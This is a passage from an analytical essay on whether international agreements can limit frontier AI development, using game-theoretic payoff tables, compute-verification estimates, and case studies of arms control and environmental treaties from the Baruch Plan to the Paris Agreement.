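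Countries with a lot to lose can also pay the others to cooperate. If warming would earn one country $10 billion a year and cost the rest $100 billion, the rest could offer it $20 billion a year to cut its emissions, and everyone would be better off. But the countries making the offer would have to agree on who pays, and each would hope that the others would pay instead.

Lerner's other example, Germany's 0.07 per cent chance of a direct asteroid hit, leaves out much of the damage an impact could do. He acknowledges that an asteroid landing in the ocean could flood distant coasts, and he cites a study that puts China, Indonesia, India, Japan and the United States at much greater risk than most countries. Four of those five have sent spacecraft beyond Earth's orbit, so most of these high-risk countries could do something about the threat. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid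 by crashing a spacecraft into it. Germany, despite its small share of the risk, helped pay for the European mission that left in 2024 to study the result.

### Broad treaties and deep ones

Even countries with identical interests may fail to cooperate. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett asked which treaties could survive with no authority to enforce them. Such a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that it can attract many members only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. When cooperation would achieve a lot, only a few countries stay in, so agreements with many members tend to require little of them.

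A simplified version of his model shows why. A hundred identical countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of $10 million, and each country's cut is worth $4 million to every country, including the one that makes it. If all of them cut pollution, each would gain $390 million. No country would cut alone, because it would pay $10 million for a benefit of $4 million. Three countries acting together would each pay $10 million and receive $12 million in benefits. None of them would leave, because the other two would then stop as well, and it would lose its $2 million gain.

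A fourth member would leave, however. It gains $6 million as a member, but if it left, the other three would carry on and it would gain $12 million at no cost. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves about 3 per cent of what full cooperation would.

If each cut is instead worth only $110,000 to each country, a treaty benefits its members only if at least 91 countries join. Each of the 91 then knows that the treaty would collapse without it, so nearly every country takes part. But even full cooperation would gain each country only $1 million.

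The model leaves out payments between countries and penalties such as Nordhaus's tariff, both of which can bring more countries into a demanding agreement. It is also less discouraging for frontier AI than for pollution, because two countries account for most frontier AI activity.

Fear of a sudden catastrophe can also hold an agreement together if people know roughly what would cause the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, had groups of volunteers contribute money towards a target, with a large loss for everyone in a group that fell short. When the volunteers knew the target, most groups reached it. When they knew only the range it lay in, nearly all groups failed. Governments negotiating over AI are closer to the second situation, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it becomes uncontrollable.

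### When restraint pays

A made-up example shows how much two states' choices can depend on how dangerous they believe a technology is. If both hold back from building it, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one races ahead, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4, because neither gains a lead. Racing may also cause a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 100, so each percentage point of risk lowers each state's expected payoff by 1. The table gives the results for three levels of risk.

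| Risk with one racer, with two | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4% | 5 | 8 | −2 | 0 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 6%, 8% | 5 | 4 | −6 | −4 | Do what the other does |
| 6%, 12% | 5 | 4 | −6 | −8 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

At the lowest risk, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 0, although they could have had 5 if both had held back. At the highest risk, each state would hold back even without a treaty.

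With risks of 6 and 8 per cent, each state wants to hold back only if the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, and both hunters prefer the stag, so the difficulty is trust. In this example, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

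A state will hold back alongside a restrained rival if racing alone carries a risk above 5 per cent. It will hold back even against a racing rival if joining the race would add more than 4 percentage points to the risk. If only the second condition is met, as when the risk is 2 per cent with one state racing and 8 per cent with both, each state wants to be the only one racing. This is a game of chicken, and if both states promised to hold back, each would be tempted to break the promise.

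### What governments believe

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the example, this holds at the two higher levels of risk but not at the lowest. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues more cautiously that a pause can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

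Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is far more pessimistic. He lists five conditions that together make a failure to cooperate what he calls a structural tragedy:

- Several actors decide independently.
- Each chooses between two options, one of which harms the others.
- The harmful option pays better whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if nobody chose it.
- Structural barriers make a promise of restraint hard to enforce.

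Dasdan argues that AI meets all five and compares badly with nuclear weapons on eight points, including the difficulty of verification and the mix of commercial and military uses. He calls his article a preliminary working paper.

Only his third condition is in dispute. It holds in the first row of the table but not in the other two, so whether AI meets it depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. As evidence, Dasdan points to the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. But a drone does not threaten to destroy the country that launches it. The war is therefore good evidence of how rivals behave when they see almost no shared danger, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if they feared a common catastrophe.

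Root (2026) finds a similar pattern in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The outlook improves only when the games include risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals, which could create conditions for cooperation.

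Fear of catastrophe may still not be enough to restrain states if their leaders fear defeat more. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when the chance of catastrophe is high, because they consider certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse. Suppose that in the third row, being left behind lowers a state's payoff by a further 20. A state facing a racing rival now gets −26 if it holds back and −8 if it races, so it does better to race. If both states were holding back, neither would have a reason to start racing, but each would need to be about 95 per cent sure that the other would hold back. Fear of defeat therefore makes restraint much harder, but the essay does not show that racing is inevitable.

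It is uncertain whether a close race between the two countries makes limits more or less workable. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a military competition is, since both countries could then reach the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. A close rival can also respond quickly to cheating. But a little cheating is enough to take the lead in a close race, so the two countries would need more accurate monitoring.

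Chinese leaders' beliefs seem closest to the first row of the table. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that they worry less than American AI companies about a threat to humanity's survival. Chinese companies have less computing power and think rapid AI self-improvement is still far off. Officials seem to agree and are more concerned about deepfakes, dependence on chatbots, and political unrest. Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale dangers more seriously, especially in cybersecurity. The Trump administration has resisted calls to slow down, although it agreed to discuss the risks with China.

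The agreements of September 2026 fit these beliefs. The planned dialogue and incident channel have no means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes limits on AI's capabilities as improbable. It describes cooperation on reporting incidents and testing models as more likely, because neither government wants criminals to get powerful hacking tools. Lerner's claim about incentives therefore fairly describes the two governments at present, but it is not a permanent fact about AI, because an accident that frightened both could change their choices even if nothing else changed.

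### Finding a large training run

Lerner's second claim, that cheap AI experiments would go unnoticed, no longer applies to frontier AI. The largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, as much as a city, and their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Few companies can make the advanced chips inside them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* notes that suppliers' records could also help reveal undeclared sites, since a data centre contains many specialised parts besides chips.

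Inspectors could borrow methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them and checks the design of nuclear plants. They could use similar cameras to confirm that AI chips had not been moved, and similar design checks to confirm that a data centre had no hidden rooms.

It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few peaceful uses, but the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Aaron Scher, who wants a treaty to stop superintelligence, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that inspectors would struggle to distinguish harmless AI from dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to deter dangerous projects with sabotage faces the same difficulty, because governments would have to know how far their rivals had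 got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the plan's supporters admit.

Large data centres matter for less time when anyone can download the models trained in them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Chan describes models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which publish many of their systems, as nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Inspectors can watch the site where a developer trains such a model, but they cannot recall it once thousands of people have copies.

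### How a limit on computing power wears out

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed limit on training computation stops being useful. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for coverage in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. If methods improve threefold each year, then after three years a developer needs only 1/27 as many operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. If they improve sixteenfold each year, the developer needs only 1/4,096 as many.

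The last column of the table below converts these totals into numbers of Nvidia H100 chips, assuming a three-month training run and about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each chip.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | About 32,000 |
| Threefold | About 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,200 |
| Sixteenfold | About 2.4 × 10²² | About 8 |

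An inspector could hardly miss 32,000 chips and might find 1,200 if there were good records of who bought them, but eight would fit in a single server. At the fastest rate, Lerner's description of cheap experiments that officials cannot see would become accurate within three years, at least for models as capable as today's largest.

However, that rate may not apply to small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement in efficiency appears only when developers train large models, and that small models have improved far more slowly. A treaty that banned large runs might also slow the research that improves small ones, but this is a guess because nobody has tried such a ban.

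Governments could lower the limit on computing power every year, but more and more ordinary businesses would then face inspections. Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but acknowledged that advances in AI could weaken it. Such a limit is therefore most useful for gaining a few years, and it becomes less useful the longer governments wait to adopt it.

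### What is not yet ready

Specialists in verification are more hopeful than Lerner. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) report that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but they think that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology. Verification is therefore partly a political question of how much access governments will give a rival.

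*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches to verification, so that one could fail without defeating the whole system. Some rely on security features built into chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Many of the technologies still have to be built and tested against determined opponents. Training spread over many smaller sites is also increasingly successful, which makes some methods harder to use, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work.

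*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is more plausible for known companies working in known buildings than for a secret military project. Some rules are also easier to check than others. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a required safety test without deciding whether each experiment in its data centre was dangerous.

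Governments would first need to learn what their own companies are doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models two rivals approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each rival first decides how closely to oversee its own industry, then repeatedly chooses to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that doesn't know what its own AI industry is doing cannot prove to others that it is complying. RAND therefore recommends domestic licences, audits, incident reports and registers of computing power, along with technology that would let a state demonstrate compliance without revealing its secrets.

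### How much detection is enough

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, fairly crude monitoring could deter both states from cheating on an agreement. In the first row of the payoff table, a state that cheats gets 8 instead of 5 if nobody notices, but 0 if its rival notices at once and starts racing too. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than complying whenever the chance of discovery is above 37.5 per cent.

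The timing of detection matters as much as its accuracy. If the rival discovers the breach only after the cheating state has gained some of its lead, the cheating state's payoff might be 4 instead of 0, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 75 per cent to deter it. If discovery came so late that the payoff was more than 5, even certain detection would not deter cheating. RAND finds that verification becomes less effective as states come to believe AGI is near, because little time remains to punish cheating. Fear of a shared catastrophe still deters some cheating, but not by a state that aims to reach AGI first. RAND suggests agreeing early on arrangements that would make a state's position after AGI arrives depend on how it behaved beforehand.

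False alarms are also a danger. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, and monitoring detects 90 per cent of cheating but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, only about 15 per cent of alarms will be real. A government that resumed racing after every alarm would usually be punishing an honest rival. Inspections of suspicious sites are therefore useful even when remote monitoring is good, although they have drawbacks too.

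Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control agreements outright. They point out that the United States and China are investing heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. The same prospect would tempt a country to cheat, and secret cheating would be easier in China than in the United States, which has a free press and independent courts. But this is a stronger objection to agreements that rely on trust than to those with strong inspections. China might still refuse to admit inspectors, and RAND's model suggests that the country with more to lose from openness determines which agreements are possible.

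Other dangers pose different problems of incentives and detection. Governments can estimate one another's carbon emissions from fuel sales and satellite measurements, so the main obstacle to a climate agreement is that countries would rather let others pay. Hardly any government would gain from the release of an engineered pathogen, but a laboratory that makes a dangerous virus can look much like one that makes vaccines. Lerner's picture of small, cheap experiments that inspectors would miss fits biology better than frontier AI.

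## What treaties on weapons and the environment have achieved

Governments have tried for decades to limit weapons and pollution through international agreements. Their record is evidence about whether states make and keep such agreements (p) and how much harm the agreements prevent (B).

### Why compliance proves little

States often promise what they meant to do anyway, so a high rate of compliance may show only that governments choose their treaties carefully. Landlocked Switzerland, for example, belongs to the International Whaling Commission and has never broken the commission's ban on commercial whaling. To learn what a treaty achieved, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

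Political scientists debated this problem in the case of an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted the rule tended to keep to it. Jana von Stein replied that these governments already differed from others before they accepted it, so the rule mostly screened out states that were unlikely to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that this selection bias was a real problem but argued that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out a real effect.

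The bias can also make treaties look worse than they are. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that some governments ratify human rights treaties without intending to keep them, because they want to join an international organisation or escape criticism. If the worst offenders ratify for such reasons, members may behave no better than non-members even when the treaty has improved the conduct of many members.

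### The broadest review

The most comprehensive evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Over ten years, the team reviewed 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties numerically (Steven Hoffman, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Democracy Without Borders). They combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies statistically. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security mostly did not, and some may have done harm.

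The team also tested four features of treaty design. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, but treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of such mechanisms in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. These findings are discouraging for the international AI proposals of late 2026, which rely mainly on testing, reporting and transparency.

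The review supports Lerner's doubts about B, but it has important limits. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and the 224 studies cover only 53 of them, according to an interview with Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Researchers study the treaties for which they can find data, so the 53 are not a random sample. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that the evidence needs to be better and broader. A few large successes can also disappear in an average, and no statistical method can count the nuclear wars that a treaty may have prevented.

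The finding on enforcement is open to the same doubt as the finding on compliance. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already want to keep. If so, adding penalties to other treaties would help less than the comparison suggests. The team probably didn't notice the pattern by chance and explain it afterwards, because a 2016 research plan that appears to belong to the same project, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed enforcement among the comparisons to make.

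Finally, the review covers only treaties that governments concluded, so it provides little evidence about p. Talks on a treaty to limit plastic pollution collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* (2025). Studies of treaties' effects leave out such failures, including that of the most ambitious arms control proposal a great power has made.

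### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a United Nations commission with the American plan for controlling them. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

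Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the commission voted 10 to 0 for the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

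Each government had reason to reject the sequence of steps the other proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own research while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Some historians blame Baruch for insisting on the veto clause, which Dean Acheson, a senior American official who had helped prepare the plan, thought unwise. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version, because in August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

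The failure supports Lerner's claim about infeasibility in the case where it matters most, a weapon that could decide a war between rivals. It also shows that having few producers does not guarantee agreement. Only one country could make the bomb in 1946, and its lead made agreement harder.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, required much less of the great powers. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, although they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they could receive help with civil nuclear power, which can also help a country build weapons.

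In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea comes close to being an exception, because it separated plutonium while still a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq also ran a secret weapons programme as a member in the 1980s. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then gave them wider powers.

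India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. Comparing them with the treaty's members may overstate its effect, because they stayed out largely to keep the option of building one. Many members did not want nuclear weapons or could not make them. West Germany and Japan had the means but relied on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Those countries might have remained without nuclear weapons even if the treaty had never existed.

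In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how inclined each state was to accept treaty commitments, so that they could compare members with non-members that had similar preferences. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to a CSIS summary, Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest this is because inspections tell governments more about one another and make cheating less worthwhile, and because people within a country can hold their leaders to a treaty commitment.

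Other researchers doubt that statistics can settle the matter. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a summary of 13 quantitative studies with varying results and questions whether anyone can identify the treaty's effect. Few states have remained outside the treaty and few have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change the answer. The treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody has reliably measured how much of the reduction is due to the treaty and how much to American alliances and threats.

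### American and Russian limits after New START

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit how many nuclear weapons the countries that already had them could keep. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, set such limits in a series of separate agreements. The last was New START, signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains.

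The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the 2018 deadline, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia refused to allow them in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. It promised to keep respecting the limits but stopped complying with the treaty's verification provisions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the United States responded with countermeasures.

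In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, again without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered Russia, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he wrote that he wanted a new and better one instead. For the first time in decades, the United States and Russia had no binding limits on their nuclear forces and were not negotiating any, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

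Trump wants the next treaty to include China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and it insists that they make large cuts first. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that when the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing the risk of their use, but announced no limits.

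New START worked for about a decade because each side could check the other's compliance and neither gave up its ability to retaliate. It had no outside enforcer, so the only penalty for a breach was that the other side would stop complying too. That penalty was not enough to preserve full compliance after the two governments fell out over Ukraine, though Russia's continued promise to respect the numerical limits suggests that those limits still suited it. Critics of arms control can fairly say that inspections ended when mistrust made them most valuable.

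### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than any nuclear treaty because it banned a whole class of weapons for everybody, but it provided for no inspections. The United States had little to lose by signing, since President Nixon had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons gave the country another way to deter an attack. American compliance is therefore weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

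The Soviet Union signed the convention, became one of the three governments responsible for keeping its official documents, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes founded in the early 1970s, helped develop weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's senior scientists, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

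This is the clearest case of a treaty failing to restrain a major power, and it was worse than having no effect because one side could work in secret behind a promise that reassured some people on the other. The earlier formula, p × (B − C), leaves out the harm that a failed agreement can do. The United States still had its nuclear deterrent, which limited the damage. A country that gave up its only protection in exchange for a similar promise would be in far greater danger. The mistrust was mutual. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

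*Our WMD treaties are working* defends the convention as one of the agreements that have curbed the spread and use of the most destructive weapons. No government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons, and the ban may have made it harder for Yeltsin to justify keeping the programme once it was public. These benefits are due partly to the convention and partly to the limited military usefulness of germs, which can infect the army that releases them.

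Governments have also found the convention hard to improve. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that it already gives them a legal basis to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. States would only have to clarify that the existing duty covers screening, but even that is likely to be politically difficult today. Meanwhile, buyers who would be refused elsewhere can order from any country without screening.

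### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful environmental treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in it over Antarctica. The protocol at first required members only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence and the alternatives improved, governments agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

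Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. The ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment. In 2009 NASA scientists modelled continued growth in CFC production of 3 per cent a year and found that it would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

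That comparison overstates what the treaty achieved, because some countries would have cut CFCs without it. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1988, the American government estimated that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefit to Americans, mostly from fewer cancers, would be about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if the rest of the world joined in. The United States therefore had ample reason to act alone, and the treaty was worth roughly another $2.2 trillion to it. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) argued that even other countries' early cuts largely matched what those countries would have chosen voluntarily. Their argument is less convincing for the later phase-out, which reached countries that had little reason of their own to pay for it.

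Two provisions helped bring those countries in. Members could not trade CFCs, or certain products that contained them, with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out could lose its supplies and its customers. This ban resembled Nordhaus's tariff but applied to specific goods. Rich countries also set up a fund in 1990 to pay poorer ones for the cost of switching. In Barrett's model, a demanding treaty keeps few members because each gains by leaving, and these measures removed much of that gain.

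The phase-out was easier partly because a few chemical companies produced most of the CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont resisted regulation for years, but it was also developing substitutes that it could expect to sell once governments banned CFCs. Most consumers switched by buying a refrigerator that used a different gas.

Members have cheated, but scientists caught the largest known case. In 2018 they reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply. Scientists could detect the breach without inspecting factories because the gas spread through the atmosphere.

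### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change has almost as many members as the Montreal Protocol, but it lets each government write its own pledge and imposes no penalty for missing it. Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments keep those pledges, and how much if they continue their current policies.

| Year of estimate | If governments keep their pledges | With current policies |
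|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3–3.5°C | – |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The 2015 figure comes from UNEP, the next two estimates from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), and the latest from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A change of method accounts for 0.1°C of the fall in 2025. Governments' current policies would lead to less warming than their 2015 pledges would have, which is real progress. But the agreement's goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, and UNEP now considers passing 1.5°C unavoidable.

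NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that the outlook on pledges worsened in 2026, partly because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement that January. American emissions also rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. UNEP has removed the American pledge from its calculations. This makes the gap between the world's pledges and its policies look smaller, but governments overall have made little progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

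Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 8 per cent higher. The Paris Agreement does not account for all of that difference. The pandemic and slower growth in China contributed. Solar and wind power have also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments adopted many of those policies for domestic reasons, such as cleaner air or less dependence on imported fuel.

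The Paris Agreement fits the trade-off Barrett described between how many countries join a treaty and how much it demands of them. Nearly every country could join because it required so little, and the United States could leave without penalty. If countries kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while the most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible requires a cut of 45 per cent.

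### Conditions for success, and frontier AI

The treaties that worked best shared some features. The table gives a rough judgement of each case, with frontier AI today for comparison.

| Case | Few producers | Acceptable substitute | Breaches easy to detect | Penalty for breach or staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | Only with intrusive inspection | Proposed, but Soviet Union refused |
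| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fairly few | For some, American protection | Mostly | Sanctions, unevenly applied |
| New START | Two | Enough weapons left to deter | Yes, during inspections | The other side stops complying |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | For nuclear powers | No | Hardly any |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Trade bans |
| Paris Agreement | No | Increasingly | Mostly | None |
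| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Only in part | Large training runs, but not their purpose | Possible against most countries |

These conditions are only a guide, because it is easy to find a pattern in six past cases. They also matter to different degrees. The Baruch Plan failed even though there were few producers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted even though its inspections are imperfect. Substitutes seem especially important, if the term includes anything that lets a government give up a technology and still get what it wanted from it. DuPont had other gases to sell, Japan had an American alliance, and Nixon had nuclear weapons, but Stalin had no substitute for an atomic bomb.

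Frontier AI has few producers for now, and inspectors could find a large training run more easily than a germ laboratory, even if they struggled to tell what it was for. Members of an agreement could punish a country that stayed out by refusing to sell it chips, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to sell CFCs to outsiders. But if the United States or China broke an agreement, the other could do little more than resume the race, which is also the penalty available under New START.

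The comparison between the Montreal Protocol and a halt to superintelligence is weakest on substitutes. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would allow existing AI systems and specialised ones, such as programs that design medicines, and these could give companies and consumers many of the benefits of AI. But they would not replace the profits developers expect from more general AI, or the military advantage governments expect. The protocol is therefore a poor model for a halt, although it may be a better one for narrower rules, such as a ban on selling systems that lack a particular safeguard, since companies could sell safer versions instead.

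Another design, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let the leading powers keep what they have and stop others from catching up. The United States and China might find this easier to accept than a halt, but it would not protect against an accident in one of their own laboratories.

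## Many independent efforts or one institution?

Lerner's objections about groupthink, decentralisation and redundancy all rest on the assumption that many people working separately will handle a danger better than one institution. His most precise support for this is two short calculations in a footnote.

### Lerner's arithmetic

Lerner imagines three safety systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, any one of which can prevent a disaster. The chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. He then imagines ten five-person teams, each with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. He thinks fifty people working together would do considerably worse because of groupthink.

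The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the systems fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables all three. The chance of disaster is then just over 0.1 per cent, about a thousand times Lerner's figure. Adding a fourth or fifth system would hardly lower that chance if the same fault disabled them too.

The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems to move its controls, and aviation experts considered it impossible to lose all three. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, the fragments disabled all three systems, and more than a hundred people died in the crash landing.

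Shared faults also reduce the benefit of having ten teams. Suppose half the time all ten rely on the same theory or faulty data, so they succeed or fail together. Their chance of success in those cases is 10 per cent, and their overall chance falls from 65 to about 38 per cent.

Lerner also assumes that a team that fails does no harm. This is true of a team looking for a mathematical proof, but a team that studies a dangerous virus might let it escape. The table shows what happens if each team also has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

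| Number of teams | Chance of a success if teams are independent | Chance of a success if they share one fate half the time | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 53% | 45% |

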